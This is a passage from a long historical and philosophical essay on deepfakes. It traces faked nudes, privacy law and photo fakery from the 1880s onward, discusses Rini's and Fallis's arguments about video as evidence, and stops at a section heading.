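He also describes a harm that repeatedly affected the same group without requiring malice from photographers. Until the 1980s, manufacturers and laboratories calibrated colour film for white skin, using reference cards that showed pale women, and photographs often lost darker faces in shadow. Harm can therefore persist through a tool's design as well as its users' motives, and DeepNude involved both.

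His remedies follow from this diagnosis. In the 1880s American journalists used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colour to a story, but by the late 1890s they had made it an insult. He suggests that people could do the same with "deepfake". He also proposes stopping people from profiting from deepfake pornography, banning its forums from mainstream sites and taking down the free tools, which might do more than detection software and cost less.

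Lake would probably agree with most of this, since she too thinks that laws alone will not solve the problem. Citron's position is less clear. She describes sexual deepfakes as the latest in a long series of abuses, but Habgood-Coote counts her work with Robert Chesney on deepfakes, democracy and national security among the writing that built up the idea of an unprecedented catastrophe. The two views are compatible, because one concerns women's pictures and the other concerns political deception.

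The remaining disagreement is about scale. Habgood-Coote argued that deepfakes changed the reliability of video only by degree, but they are now so easy to make that even a change of degree may overwhelm the institutions that deal with them. A police unit or moderation team that can handle ten complaints a week may fail completely at a thousand. His proposal to take down the tools has also become harder to carry out because general-purpose chatbots can now make the pictures.

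### Where the argument is open to attack

The wish to abuse may be perfectly stable and still tell a forecaster nothing about how much abuse to expect. That depends on how many people hold the wish weakly. Roughly,

number of abusers = population × share of people whose wish outweighs the effort and the risk

Suppose that in a population of a million, 50 people would spend a week making a fake nude of someone they know, 500 would spend an hour and 20,000 would spend a minute. Cutting the work from a week to an hour multiplies the number of abusers by ten, and cutting it from an hour to a minute multiplies it by another forty. If only 600 people would spend a minute, the second cut adds just a fifth. The history of the Kodak does not show which of these populations is the real one. Specialists also misjudged how far the abuse would spread. According to Lawfare, researchers expected people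 to use AI tools for harassment but long assumed that the results would stay in obscure parts of the internet. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* reports an estimate that Grok then produced 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days.

Companies also influence how much effort abuse requires. McGlynn told the magazine Dazed that Musk and X had deliberately given their chatbot fewer safeguards than its competitors had, and called this "misogyny by design". Digital Rights Watch's *AI corporations creating abuse images is not an inevitability* (2026) makes the same point in its title, though it also quotes the researcher Caitlin McGrane as saying that every new image or text generator gets used to abuse women. If McGlynn and Digital Rights Watch are right, abuse does not simply get easier as technology improves, and a forecast of its volume also depends on company policy. Defenders of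 the persistent-harm account can answer that knowing the direction of the trend still gives forecasters a reason not to lower their estimates merely because newspapers have lost interest.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Anyone who starts from a deepfake and searches the 1880s for something similar will find it, but will miss the technologies that brought little abuse. Lawsuits are also a selective record, because they cover only women who were able and willing to sue. A reviewer on the historians' website H-Soz-Kult praises Lake's archival work but finds too little discussion in her book of how the court papers she quotes came to be written. In her favour, Lake told the Monash podcast that she set out to study how the law coped with photography and cinema in general, and only then discovered how many of the cases women had brought, so she did not pick the topic to fit the thesis. Together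 with the 1888 fakes and the 2017 article, her research makes it fairly certain that the abuse recurs, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a new technology brings a lot of it. A better test would list picture technologies in advance, including dull ones, and look for the abuse in each.

Some abuses have declined, and Citron says only that *some* past invasions of sexual privacy persist. The inspection of enslaved people ended with slavery, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down the sodomy laws that had exposed gay people's bedrooms to the police. Faked pictures became less common in newspapers after the 1930s, once press photographers came to regard faking as a breach of professional standards. Each decline had an identifiable cause, whether a court, a political upheaval or a profession that could punish its members. No editor can punish an anonymous user of a nudification tool.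 The declines are consistent with the argument's third premise, that abuse persists while abusers risk little, so a forecaster should revise the estimate when that risk changes.

New laws carry their own risks. After fakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, the criminologist Lara Karaian questioned the demand for new criminal offences and the habit of equating deepfake pornography with misogyny and sexual harm. Citron concedes that legal overreach has drawbacks. Ding and colleagues report that several American states have criminalised the creation of AI-made intimate images without clearly defining who counts as the creator, which could leave developers and users unsure of their legal position. A ban on creation, which McGlynn and Toparlak favour, would also cover pictures that their makers never show to anyone.

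In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, Keren-Paz (2025) proposes rules for civil liability. He would hold distributors liable even when viewers know the picture is fake, but would exempt images of fictional characters whom nobody would reasonably take for a real person. He would also exempt people who make a fake purely for their own use, though he sees a good case for liability if the person shown finds out.

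So far the documented failures have mostly come from laws that were too narrow. In 2017, McGlynn and colleagues wrote that English law required a sexual motive for voyeurism and an intention to distress the victim for the offence of sharing private sexual images. A man who shared a secretly taken picture to amuse his friends might be guilty of neither offence. Legislators could drop these motive requirements and still define precisely which pictures, of which people, the law covers.

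## Pictures taken, sold and faked without consent, from 1888 onwards

Americans began to complain in the 1880s about photographs that strangers took, sold or altered, and in 1903 New York passed the first privacy statute in the common-law world. Supporters of the panic account can call this a success, since people got used to cameras and the law dealt with the abuses that turned out to be real. Lake and other supporters of the persistent-harm account would answer that the law settled a complaint about advertising but left women with little protection against sexual pictures. The dates and wording of the laws help decide between the two accounts.

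### The sitter's contract and the hidden camera

Until the 1880s photographers usually needed their subjects to come to a studio and sit still, so contract law could deal with misuse of the pictures. In *Pollard v. Photographic Company* (1888), an English judge stopped a photographer from exhibiting a customer's portrait or selling copies, because their contract implied that he would not. Two Boston lawyers, Warren and Brandeis, pointed to a gap in this protection in *The Right to Privacy* (*Harvard Law Review*, December 1890). The judge in *Pollard* had asked what would happen if someone took the negative "on the sly", and the customer's lawyer conceded that there would then be no contract to rely on.

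George Eastman's Kodak went on sale in the same year and made such pictures easy. *Privacy and the Other Miss M* (Glancy, 1989) quotes an advertisement that called it the smallest and lightest of all "Detective Cameras", a type that people could use unnoticed. It weighed 35 ounces and took 100 pictures. Owners posted the whole camera to the factory, which developed the film and reloaded it, so they needed no chemicals and almost no skill. Smithsonian magazine reports that the company had sold 1.2 million cameras by 1905 and that nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the country had about 84 million people.

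Newspapers called the cameras "deadly weapons" and their owners "Kodak fiends". Some of the fear was about being photographed by strangers. The wealthy Reginald Vanderbilt horsewhipped a man who, he said, had photographed him without permission. Women had a more specific reason to worry. One advertisement quoted in The Conversation promised that there were "no game laws for those who hunt with a Kodak". In 1889 the *New York Times* described pretty girls as the "natural prey" of amateur photographers, and predicted that a man rejected by a woman might photograph her off guard "just out of spite".

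### Heads on other women's bodies

The worst recorded abuse from 1888 did not depend on the Kodak. Le Grange Brown, a 30-year-old professional photographer in New York, had taken portraits of hundreds of young society women at social events. Lake writes in The Conversation that he was accused of pasting their heads onto pictures of naked bodies and showing and selling the results in saloons. Smithsonian magazine, citing the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle*, reports that the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock had a photographer arrested that year for selling such pictures. This is almost certainly the same case, although the magazine calls the man an amateur.

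Existing law therefore reached the photographer quickly, but its purpose was to protect public decency. If Comstock relied on obscenity law, as he usually did, it made no difference whose heads were in the pictures. That law gave the women no claim of their own and no protection against a picture that was humiliating but not obscene.

In March 1888 John Robert Thomas, a Republican congressman, introduced "A Bill to Protect Ladies", which would have banned the use of women's portraits for advertising and trade without their written consent. According to History News Network, Thomas was reacting to advertisers who had put the face of Frances Cleveland, the president's wife, on everything from cosmetics to ashtrays. His bill protected women who were married or related to American citizens, as if a woman's likeness belonged to the men of her family. Professional photographers opposed it fiercely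 and it failed.

Even if the bill had passed, it would have addressed the First Lady's problem more than that of the women in Brown's pictures. Two years later the *Ladies' Home Journal* still left prevention to the customer. It assured readers that most photographers were honourable, but warned them to check a man's standing before trusting him with their negatives.

### Marion Manola and the right to be let alone

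In June 1890 the comic-opera singer Marion Manola was appearing in tights as a young man in *Castles in the Air* at the Broadway Theatre in New York. She had refused to let the company photograph her in costume, but during a performance its manager, Benjamin Stevens, and a photographer named Myers took her picture with a flash from one of the boxes. She covered her face with her mantle and ran off the stage, then returned to finish the show. Within days she had a court order against the use of the picture.

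Lake describes this as sexual exploitation and says the men turned the picture into an erotic postcard. Glancy, who reconstructs the episode from newspapers of the time, thinks it was an advertising stunt. The photographer did all he could to attract the audience's attention, and the flash powder of the day gave off a lot of smoke. Nobody came to court to oppose the singer, probably because Stevens already had his free publicity. After she got the order, the *New York Times* remarked that her tights would probably not appear in comic-opera advertisements again. Glancy's account is more detailed, and it makes a trade in postcards seem unlikely.

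Manola wore tights on stage every night and had posed for studio portraits in them. But she disliked the thought of her nine-year-old daughter, a pupil at a convent school, seeing such a picture for sale in the shops on Broadway. She objected to losing control over where the picture went. Someone who has willingly sent a nude photograph to a partner can make the same objection when the partner passes it on.

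The case had very little value as a precedent. No law report printed it. Nobody had contested the order, as another New York court observed the following year in *Schuyler v. Curtis*. The case is famous because Warren and Brandeis described it in a footnote. Lake's article *Privacy, Property or Propriety* treats their essay as only one of many attempts to find a remedy. The popular story that photographers provoked the essay by intruding on a wedding in Warren's family is false, as H-Soz-Kult notes.

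"The Right to Privacy" is mostly about newspaper gossip, but Warren and Brandeis's clearest example was photography. Libel law protected reputation, so it could not help a person whose picture was accurate or flattering. Contract law bound only a photographer whom the sitter had hired. Yet courts had long stopped people from publishing others' private letters and diaries, however worthless the contents, and in 1849 an English court had even barred a printed description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. The owners in these cases wanted to keep their work private, not sell it, which ordinary property law could not easily explain. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts had been protecting an "inviolate personality", and that judges could extend this protection to a person's face and private life without inventing a new principle.

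Warren and Brandeis wanted damages for hurt feelings in every case and court orders against publication in a few. Criminal penalties would need legislation. The right would not cover matters of public interest, and it would end once a person had agreed to publication. Neither truth nor an absence of malice would be a defence. Their position on malice was stricter than the English legislation that McGlynn and her colleagues criticised in 2017, which excused people who shared a private sexual picture without intending to distress the person in it.

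### What New York refused, and what it then granted

The argument reached New York's highest court in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box* (1902). Abigail Roberson, a teenager, had found her portrait on advertisements for Franklin Mills flour under the slogan "Flour of the Family". The company had distributed 25,000 copies. She said people who recognised her had jeered at her, and the shock had put her to bed under a doctor's care.

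The court rejected her claim by four votes to three. According to the majority opinion, quoted by Meyerowitz Communications, the judges could find no precedent for a "right to be let alone" and no mention of one by the great legal commentators, and nobody seemed to have asserted one before about 1890. Alton Parker, the chief judge, added that the portrait was "a very good one" which others might take as a compliment. A flattering picture could not be a libel, so libel law gave Roberson no remedy either, which was the gap in the law that Warren and Brandeis had described.

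Newspapers protested, and at its next session, in 1903, the legislature passed a law with two short sections (Rosenthal and Werbin, 2018, *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law*). The first made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" without written consent, or a parent's consent for a minor. The second let the person sue for damages and for an order stopping the use. Lawmakers have since added voice and likeness, but the law still covers only uses for advertising or trade without written consent (New York State Senate, *Right of privacy*; Justia, 2024, *Action for Injunction and for Damages*).

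Under this statute, people could still photograph strangers, newspapers could still print the pictures, and anyone could show them publicly for non-commercial purposes. New York's courts have also treated the statute as the state's only remedy for a breach of privacy. That rules out claims that other states allow, such as one for presenting a person in a false light. It also rules out a claim for publishing embarrassing private facts, as the Digital Media Law Project's *Publication of Private Facts in New York* explains.

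The wording gives odd results when applied to faked nudes. Brown sold his pictures, so a lawyer could have argued that he was using the women's portraits for trade. But the statute would not have covered a man who made the same picture out of spite and passed it round for free.

Two decisions that Rosenthal and Werbin describe show the difference advertising makes. In 1984 the Court of Appeals allowed a mother and daughter to sue over a photograph, taken from behind, in an advertisement for a cellulite treatment. Their faces did not show, but the mother's husband had recognised them. In 2000 the same court considered a magazine that had used a stock photograph of a young model to illustrate a story about a 14-year-old who got drunk and had sex with three men. The model had nothing to do with the events and, on any ordinary view, had suffered the greater injury, but she lost because the picture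 had a real connection with a newsworthy article.

Georgia's judges recognized a right of privacy without a statute. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), Paolo Pavesich sued an insurance company, its agent and a photographer over an advertisement in the *Atlanta Constitution* that used his likeness. The Supreme Court of Georgia ruled that publishing someone's picture in an advertisement without consent violated that person's right of privacy. It found the right in the common law, as Warren and Brandeis had urged.

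*Pavesich* was about advertising, but judges could extend a common-law right in a way that New York's courts could not extend their statute. In *Bazemore v. Savannah Hospital* (1930), the Supreme Court of Georgia let parents proceed with a suit over the publication of their dead child's picture. Judges can also narrow the right. A 2013 Georgia ruling suggested that private people whose pictures others exploit can recover only the commercial value of the use, which may be very little for an unknown person, and nothing for the insult to their dignity. Right of Publicity Roadmap finds this result hard to reconcile with *Pavesich*.

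### The faked nude after 1888

Brown's trade continued while courts argued over advertisements. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos*, a newsletter article based on old newspaper clippings, mentions an 1891 report from Chicago about the arrest of a "gang of scamps" who sold fake nudes of society women. In 1905 another gang threatened to circulate "indecent trick photographs" unless its victims paid. A 1912 federal bill against fraudulent photographs would have covered such pictures, but its supporters were worried about souvenirs showing tourists beside the president. The bill died in the Senate.

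The best documented early case began in a North Dakota prison. According to *Blackmailers' Plot in Prison* (Papers Past, January 1937), Theodore Larson, who was serving a life sentence there for three murders, laid the heads of famous opera singers over photographs of nude women that a guard named George Schultz had smuggled in. He then photographed the result, which hid the joins. Another inmate, Frank Fowler, wrote the demands for money, and the guard allegedly made sure the letters got out. The targets included Lily Pons and the sisters Rosa and Carmela Ponselle. The men used the prison's equipment for taking identification photographs of inmates, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Faked Lewd Pictures* (1936).

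Papers Past's *Prison Plot Alleged* reports that police arrested five men in November 1936 and that prosecutors charged four of them with conspiracy. The authorities could act because the demand for money was already a crime. If Larson had made the pictures only to amuse the other prisoners, the singers would have had no obvious legal remedy.

Editing software and the web later removed the need for a darkroom. By the 2010s there were websites of "celebrity fakes", which put famous faces on other people's naked bodies. *Celebrity Fakes*, a guide that Walters updated in December 2019, describes the sites as popular and profitable. Walters is a lawyer for the adult industry and was writing for people who might run such a site, so his list of legal risks helps show how weak the victims' position was.

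Copyright was the strongest claim, with damages of up to $150,000 for each picture, but it belonged to whoever had taken the original photograph. Lake found that a century earlier, too, the photographer had a stronger right than the person pictured. An actress could sue for defamation, but her chances fell if the site stated clearly that the pictures were fake. She could also claim that the site was exploiting her fame, though the site might reply that the picture was a parody. If users rather than the site's owner had posted the pictures, federal law protected the owner from most of these claims. An ordinary woman had even fewer claims, since she had no fame to exploit.

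During the same years, legislators began to act against former partners and others who shared real intimate pictures without consent. New Jersey made this a crime in 2004 and England in 2015. These laws addressed the injury much more directly than the 1903 statute had, because they applied whether or not anyone was advertising or selling something. But they were written for private pictures that someone had leaked, whereas a faked nude starts from an ordinary portrait that may already be public. The English offence excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them, such as Brown's.

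Scotland's 2016 act covered altered pictures, and Virginia amended its law in July 2019 to cover them too. A New York law signed in November 2020 dealt with the unlawful publication of sexually explicit depictions, as Right of Publicity Roadmap notes. The federal Take It Down Act followed in 2025.

### What became of each fear

The dates allow a rough measure of how long victims waited for a law designed for their injury.

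| Abuse | Early dated case | Law made for it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using someone's face in an advertisement | 1888 (Frances Cleveland) | New York, 1903 | 15 years |
| Photographing someone in the street | 1888 (the Kodak) | None of general application in the United States | No remedy |
| Blackmail with a faked nude | 1905 | Extortion law already applied | None |
| Selling or sharing a faked nude | 1888 (Brown) | Scotland, 2016; Virginia, 2019; New York, 2020 | 128 to 132 years |

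The fear of cameras in public places eased without any remedy, so it counts as "faded". Parker, the judge who had ruled against Roberson, complained while running for president in 1904 that he wanted to put his hands in his pockets without some fellow photographing him. Roberson replied publicly that he had "no such right", which would still be correct today. Strangers went on photographing people, as predicted, and newspapers paid twice as much for pictures taken unawares as for studio portraits. But most people stopped regarding being photographed by strangers as an injury. This is the strongest part of the panic account's case, although it does not extend to pictures taken secretly of people's bodies, which still lead to prosecutions.

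The use of faces in advertising was "absorbed". Eight states recognised a right to privacy by 1910, five through their courts and three by statute, and a majority did so by the 1940s, according to *Privacy and the Right to One's Image* (Barbas, 2018). Abuses have continued throughout. In 1904 a whiskey company bought the portrait of an Iowa widow who never drank and published it with an invented testimonial. More recently, Barbas writes, a mother discovered that Facebook had put her daughter's picture in an advertisement for an ice cream shop because the girl had "liked" its page. People who had the same experience sued, using an established kind of claim.

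Law probably worked here because the offenders were advertisers, who have to tell the public their names, usually have money to pay damages, and can get a signed release cheaply. None of this is true of a man selling pictures in a saloon or running an anonymous website. A forecaster who expects law to handle a new abuse should therefore ask whether victims can find the abuser and whether he has anything to lose. Both are true of much commercial misuse of AI-made likenesses, but usually not of a fake nude posted anonymously, unless the law applies to the company that made the tool or hosts the picture.

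The sexual use of women's pictures without consent meets the definition of "persisted". Police or newspapers recorded it in 1888, 1891, 1905 and 1936, and it was a business on the web before anyone used the word deepfake. This is enough to reject any claim that privacy law had solved the problem by the time AI arrived. The early record supports little more. The cases before 1937 come from brief newspaper reports that disagree about details. According to one, the opera plot was "nipped in the bud", while according to another, a group in Buffalo carried out the blackmail. Nobody counted victims. Reporters heard about a case when there was an arrest or a famous name, so they would have missed women who quietly paid a blackmailer.

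Lawsuits are no better a guide to how common the abuse was. Barbas cites research showing that libel cases before the New York Supreme Court increased more than twentyfold between 1870 and 1910, and she attributes this partly to people's growing concern with their image, as well as to a more intrusive press. A rise in suits over photographs could have both causes too. Four reports in five decades are consistent with a few dozen victims or with thousands who kept silent.

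The law on faked nudes may have taken so long because legislators ignored a common injury, since its victims were women who were ashamed to complain, or because they saw too few cases to bother with. Larson needed a darkroom, a supply of nude photographs and a corrupt guard, which suggests that few people could make such pictures. If so, the old laws were never tested against large numbers of them, and the fact that those laws seemed adequate for most of the twentieth century gives little reassurance now that anyone can make a faked nude in a minute.

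## Faked and retouched photographs: whether trust in pictures collapsed

Faked nudes raise fears for the people in the pictures. Another old fear is that once the public learns how easily photographs can mislead, people will stop believing them, and newspapers, courts and historians will lose some of their best evidence. Journalists made this forecast in 1869, 1897, 1985 and 1990, and from 2018 others made it about video.

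### One forecast, four times

The 1869 case against William Mumler, who sold ghost portraits, was a preliminary hearing that lasted seven days. Photographers explained how to produce a ghost in the darkroom, and the showman P. T. Barnum testified against Mumler, according to the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*. The judge let Mumler go for lack of proof. The *New York World* then asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Its writer imagined the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in the embraces of "a festive Fleurette", and expected ruined reputations and confused historians. National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos' after the Civil War* describes the *World* as Mumler's opponent in court, so the warning came from the side that had just lost.

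The case suggests that people believed photographs too readily. In Boston a former client had recognised one of Mumler's ghosts as his wife, who was still alive, yet Mumler moved to New York and opened a studio on Broadway. Many sitters still believed in him after experts had explained the trick.

In 1897 a writer in the *New-York Tribune* placed the saying that photographs do not lie among "the growing host of exploded notions". The writer, quoted in PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs*, blamed retouchers who altered negatives to please the vain. Two years later a former president of the Photographers' Association of America said that the public regarded the camera's work as "the embodiment of the truth". He was promoting his own trade, but the two statements show that confident remarks about public trust are weak evidence of what the public believed.

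In 1985, *Digital Retouching*, by Brand, Kelly and Kinney in *Whole Earth Review*, described machines from firms such as Scitex that digitized photographs and let operators change them without a visible trace. *National Geographic* had already moved a pyramid in a photograph to make it fit the cover. A specialist at Lucasfilm told them, "You can throw out photographs as evidence." Kelly called the previous hundred years of reliable photography an anomaly and concluded that people would have to trust a picture's source because they could no longer trust the medium.

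Lasica (1989), in *Photographs that lie*, put the price of the machines at between $300,000 and $2 million, but noted that software for an $8,000 personal computer was starting to do the same work. George Wedding, the director of photography at the *Sacramento Bee*, warned him that the photograph as a record of fact might no longer exist "in three or four years". *Newsweek*'s 1990 article, which Westling later used as his example of a false alarm, was part of the same wave of warnings. In 2008 Kelly, in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*, extended the 1985 cover story's forecast to video.

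Wedding's warning is the only one of these with a deadline, and it proved wrong, because in 1993 newspapers were still printing photographs as records of fact and readers were still treating them that way. Two smaller predictions from 1985 did better. Brand predicted that within a year *National Geographic* would have to promise in print not to edit the content of its photographs electronically. By 1989 its associate art director had told Lasica that the magazine would never again use the machine to move one of the Seven Wonders or to delete anything unpleasant. The promise came late, and in an interview rather than a notice to readers, but Brand was right about the direction. Kelly's idea that trust would move from the medium to the source is very close to the explanation philosophers later gave for why trust did not collapse.

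### What the fakers made

Fineman's *Faking It* documents that nearly every alteration people now associate with Photoshop existed before computers. Many of the fakes were jokes or flattery, but some were political.

After the defeat of the Paris Commune, the radical government that held the city for two months in 1871, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert published a series called *Les Crimes de la Commune*. He photographed the streets where killings had taken place, posed actors as the killers and victims, and replaced the actors' heads with those of real Communards, using portraits from his own stock and pictures he had taken in prison. He then painted in smoke and blood, and sold the results as prints and postcards with dates and lists of names. It is uncertain how many buyers were deceived. In his article on deepfakes, Habgood-Coote writes that it is unclear whether people were fooled,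 though likely enough. In Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), he says the pictures seem to have convinced a large part of the French public. At least one historian in the 1930s still took them for unaltered photographs of staged scenes.

The *New York Evening Graphic* made its "composographs" in much the same way during the 1920s and 1930s. Its staff photographed actors on a set, pasted in stock portraits of the people in a current scandal, and printed the result as an illustration of an event no one had photographed. In January 1927, one showed the property tycoon "Daddy" Browning quarreling with his teenage wife, Peaches. The paper was nicknamed the Porno-Graphic, and its readers had reason to know it was sensationalist.

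In 1950 Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland led a Senate inquiry that dismissed Joseph McCarthy's claims about Communists in the State Department. During that autumn's election, supporters of his Republican opponent, John Marshall Butler, distributed a tabloid with a picture that appeared to show Tydings deep in conversation with Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party. Someone had joined two unrelated photographs. The caption called the picture a composite, in small type and without explanation. Tydings lost. A Senate committee condemned the tabloid the following year, but Butler kept his seat. Nobody can say how many votes the picture changed, because other things also hurt Tydings that year, including strong anti-Communist feeling. The case still shows that labeling a fake picture doesn't necessarily stop it from misleading people, and that a penalty imposed after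 an election comes too late to help the losing candidate.

### How "fake" became a disgrace

If photographs were this easy to falsify, something other than the camera must have led people to keep trusting them. Tucher (2017), in *I believe in faking*, traces much of that trust to a quarrel among photographers between about 1885 and 1910.

The quarrel over faking began with reporters. They still used "fake" as a neutral word in 1887, when an article in a trade journal defended turning a professor's 23-year-old "washed-out blonde" into a brunette of sixteen because readers would prefer her. An 1894 handbook allowed reporters to use imagination "in non-essentials". But some newspapers began to compete on verified facts, and their reporters started to think of themselves as professionals. By the late 1890s, even the sensational *World* had signs in its newsrooms that read "Accuracy, Accuracy,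 Accuracy!"

Commercial and artistic photographers took up the word "fake" just as reporters were dropping it. In 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America that he believed in faking, and reportedly drew enthusiastic applause. These photographers thought skilled alteration distinguished an artist from anyone with a Kodak. News photographers, a new occupation around 1900, needed to distinguish themselves from the artists. They said that the camera showed what had been in front of it, and they publicized the trouble they took to get their pictures. One carried his equipment up a cable of the Brooklyn Bridge, and another was almost run over by racehorses. A veteran advised colleagues to sacrifice art to subject matter. Calling a rival a "faker" now meant that he did not belong in the profession.

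Tucher's account weakens the idea that people trusted photographs until fakes appeared. At Gettysburg in 1863, Alexander Gardner and Timothy O'Sullivan moved corpses to improve their compositions, and labelled the same bodies as Union dead in one picture and Confederate dead in another. Through the 1890s, many editors and readers preferred artists' engravings to photographs, which they found murky and dull. Trust in news photographs therefore grew after decades of open faking, during which nobody had thought of photographs as journalism. It grew because a group of people benefited from being trusted and had editors who could punish cheats.

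News organizations had to renew the rule against altering photographs when digital editing arrived. In 1985 Kelly found that *Time* had no written guidelines on digital alteration, only a standing policy from senior staff. After an editor at the *Asbury Park Press* removed a man from a news photograph and filled the gap with a copied section of wall, the paper banned such alterations. Lasica reported that by the end of the decade most American newspapers forbade retouching news pictures and treated faking as grounds for dismissal.

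Competitions took on some of the enforcement. The Intercept's *How Photography Can Destroy Reality* (2015) reports that World Press Photo, the best-known prize for news pictures, disqualified almost three times as many entries that year as the year before. The increase could reflect either more cheating or stricter checking. The boundary between acceptable editing and manipulation is also hard to draw. In 2013, complaints that Paul Hansen's winning picture of a funeral in Gaza looked unreal led to an investigation, but the dispute concerned only the tone of the image, not anything he had added or removed.

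### Why courts kept admitting photographs

Brand and colleagues opened their 1985 article with an imaginary lawyer whose client appears in a photograph in a motel bedroom with a woman who is not his wife. The lawyer argues that the judge must exclude the picture because it could be a fake and nobody can prove that it isn't. If courts accepted this argument, digital retouching would have ended the use of photographs as evidence.

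American courts use a much lower threshold, and had done so for about a century when the article appeared. Nineteenth-century judges came to treat a photograph rather like a map or a diagram, as an aid to a witness's sworn testimony. A witness who knew the scene swore that the picture represented it fairly, and the other side could cross-examine the witness. In *Cowley v. People* (1881), New York's highest court approved the use of photographs of a starved child in the prosecution of the clergyman who ran the home where the boy had lived.

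From the middle of the twentieth century, courts also accepted pictures from unattended cameras, such as a bank's security camera, without a witness who had seen the scene, if someone could explain how the system worked and why its output was reliable. To introduce a picture under the US federal rules of evidence that took effect in 1975, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the picture is what the party says it is. The other side can still argue that it is fake, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

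People who predicted that photographs would vanish from courtrooms misunderstood why courts used them. They had a stronger argument about cases in which no honest witness saw the event, because then the jury depends on the camera and on whoever was in charge of it.

### The federal bill of 1912

Professional discipline and courtroom procedure did nothing about the fakes that ordinary shops sold. The United States came close to a general law against them in 1912.

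In 1911, shops in Washington were selling tourists faked photographs of themselves with President William Taft. A US attorney ordered the shops to stop, although no law forbade the trade, and the White House refused to endorse one of them. The following year, the authorities found such a picture on a fugitive wanted for people trafficking, who had reportedly used it to win his victims' confidence. The Justice Department drafted a bill, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced it on 29 July 1912. According to Pessimists Archive, Lodge had been troubled by a photograph of himself with someone he did not know.

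The bill would have made it a crime "to make, sell, publish, or show" any "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of a person who had not given permission, or any picture that purported to be such a photograph. The penalty was up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000, about $32,000 today. A prosecutor would not have had to prove that anyone was deceived or harmed, so a comic postcard would have fallen under the same rule as the trafficker's portrait.

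A Pennsylvania newspaper, the *Intelligencer Journal*, welcomed the bill and wrote of "photographic crimes". The magazine *American Photography* called it "indefensible" and predicted that photographers and publishers would be "continually liable to blackmailing suits". The objection had some force, because portrait studios routinely retouched their pictures and the word "untrue" set no obvious limit. On 8 September the *New-York Tribune* printed pictures, all faked by a commercial firm, of the three main presidential candidates riding an elephant, a donkey and a moose. If the bill had been law, the editors would have needed permission from Taft, Woodrow Wilson and Theodore Roosevelt to publish the joke.

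The bill apparently never came to a vote. No record explains why, but the most likely reasons are its breadth and the photographic trade's hostility. Its supporters' main example was also weak, since people trafficking was already a crime and the police were already looking for the man. Women whose heads appeared on naked bodies had the most to gain, but they played no part in the debate. The trade in presidential souvenirs resumed when Wilson took office. Taft's own side was no more honest. A photograph that appeared in 1913 showed him riding a carabao, the national animal of the Philippines. In 2018 the researcher Bob Couttie found the 1908 original, in which Taft sits in the same pose on a horse.

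Pessimists Archive treats the episode as a warning against broad laws aimed at speculative harms. This fits the panic account's forecast about legislation made in alarm, except that here the bill failed. Its failure also had a downside, because nothing narrower replaced it.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Philosophers have argued about whether we can learn anything about deepfakes from the survival of photography. Rini (2020) makes the most developed case for alarm in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*.

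Most of what we know comes from what other people tell us. Rini argues that recordings help keep those people honest. Sometimes they do so directly, as in 1974, when President Nixon's own tape contradicted months of denials, or in 2018, when a Japanese finance official denied harassing a reporter and then had to resign because her phone had recorded him. More often, people describe an event more carefully because they know somebody may have filmed it.

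Rini thinks a recording can do this only because watching it is close to seeing the event. Someone looking at a painting has only the painter's word. If any video might be a deepfake, its viewers also have only the word of whoever supplied it, which is a poor check on anyone else's word. Rini therefore worries less that people will believe fakes than that repeated public disputes over whether tapes are real will lead viewers to distrust every tape. A politician caught on camera could then say that the video was a deepfake, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. Rini was thinking "perhaps five years or ten" ahead, which means between 2025 and 2030.

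She takes seriously the objection that people adapted to Photoshop, and gives four replies. First, video feels more lifelike than a still picture. Second, a machine can quickly make more fakes to back up an initial one, whereas in 2016 two videos from different angles were enough to show that Donald Trump's campaign manager had grabbed a reporter. Third, fakers can flood the public with conflicting videos until people give up judging them. Fourth, people have relied on video to check still photographs. When a picture of Joe Biden apparently sucking his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for footage of the same moment.

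If people kept trusting photographs after 1990 because video could back them up, that trust is almost no evidence about video, which has no stronger kind of recording to back it up. But earlier history is evidence against this explanation. News photographs gained their authority around 1900, when there was very little film to check them against, and the film that existed was no more reliable. Some of the footage that audiences saw of the Spanish-American War in 1898 used toy boats for the naval battles. Editors and professional reputation provided the backing that Rini assigns to video.

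### How much a fake takes away

Don Fallis makes a weaker claim in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), that deepfakes reduce the amount of information a video carries. He takes his definition of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, as Cavedon-Taylor explains in *Deepfakes*. A signal carries the information that something happened if the signal is more likely when it happened than when it did not, and the greater the difference, the more information it carries. The stripes of a coral snake indicate venom, but less reliably as harmless snakes with the same stripes become more common.

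To use invented figures, suppose a viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a mayor took a bribe. If he took one, there is a 20% chance that a video of it would surface. If he did not, there is a 0.1% chance that a convincing fake would surface.

odds after seeing the video = (1/99) × (0.20/0.001) ≈ 2, or a probability of about 67%

Now let faking become cheap, so that the chance of a convincing fake rises to 2%.

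odds after seeing the video = (1/99) × (0.20/0.02) ≈ 0.1, or a probability of about 9%

The video is still some evidence, since 9% is well above 1%. But a genuine video that once would have made the viewer think the mayor was probably guilty now leaves her thinking he is probably innocent. If he did take the bribe, he benefits from her doubt, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Fallis went further in an interview for Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), saying that where deepfakes are cheap and easy, videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing". That is the limiting case of the calculation, where a fake is as likely to appear as a real recording.

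### The reply from norms, and where it needs gatekeepers

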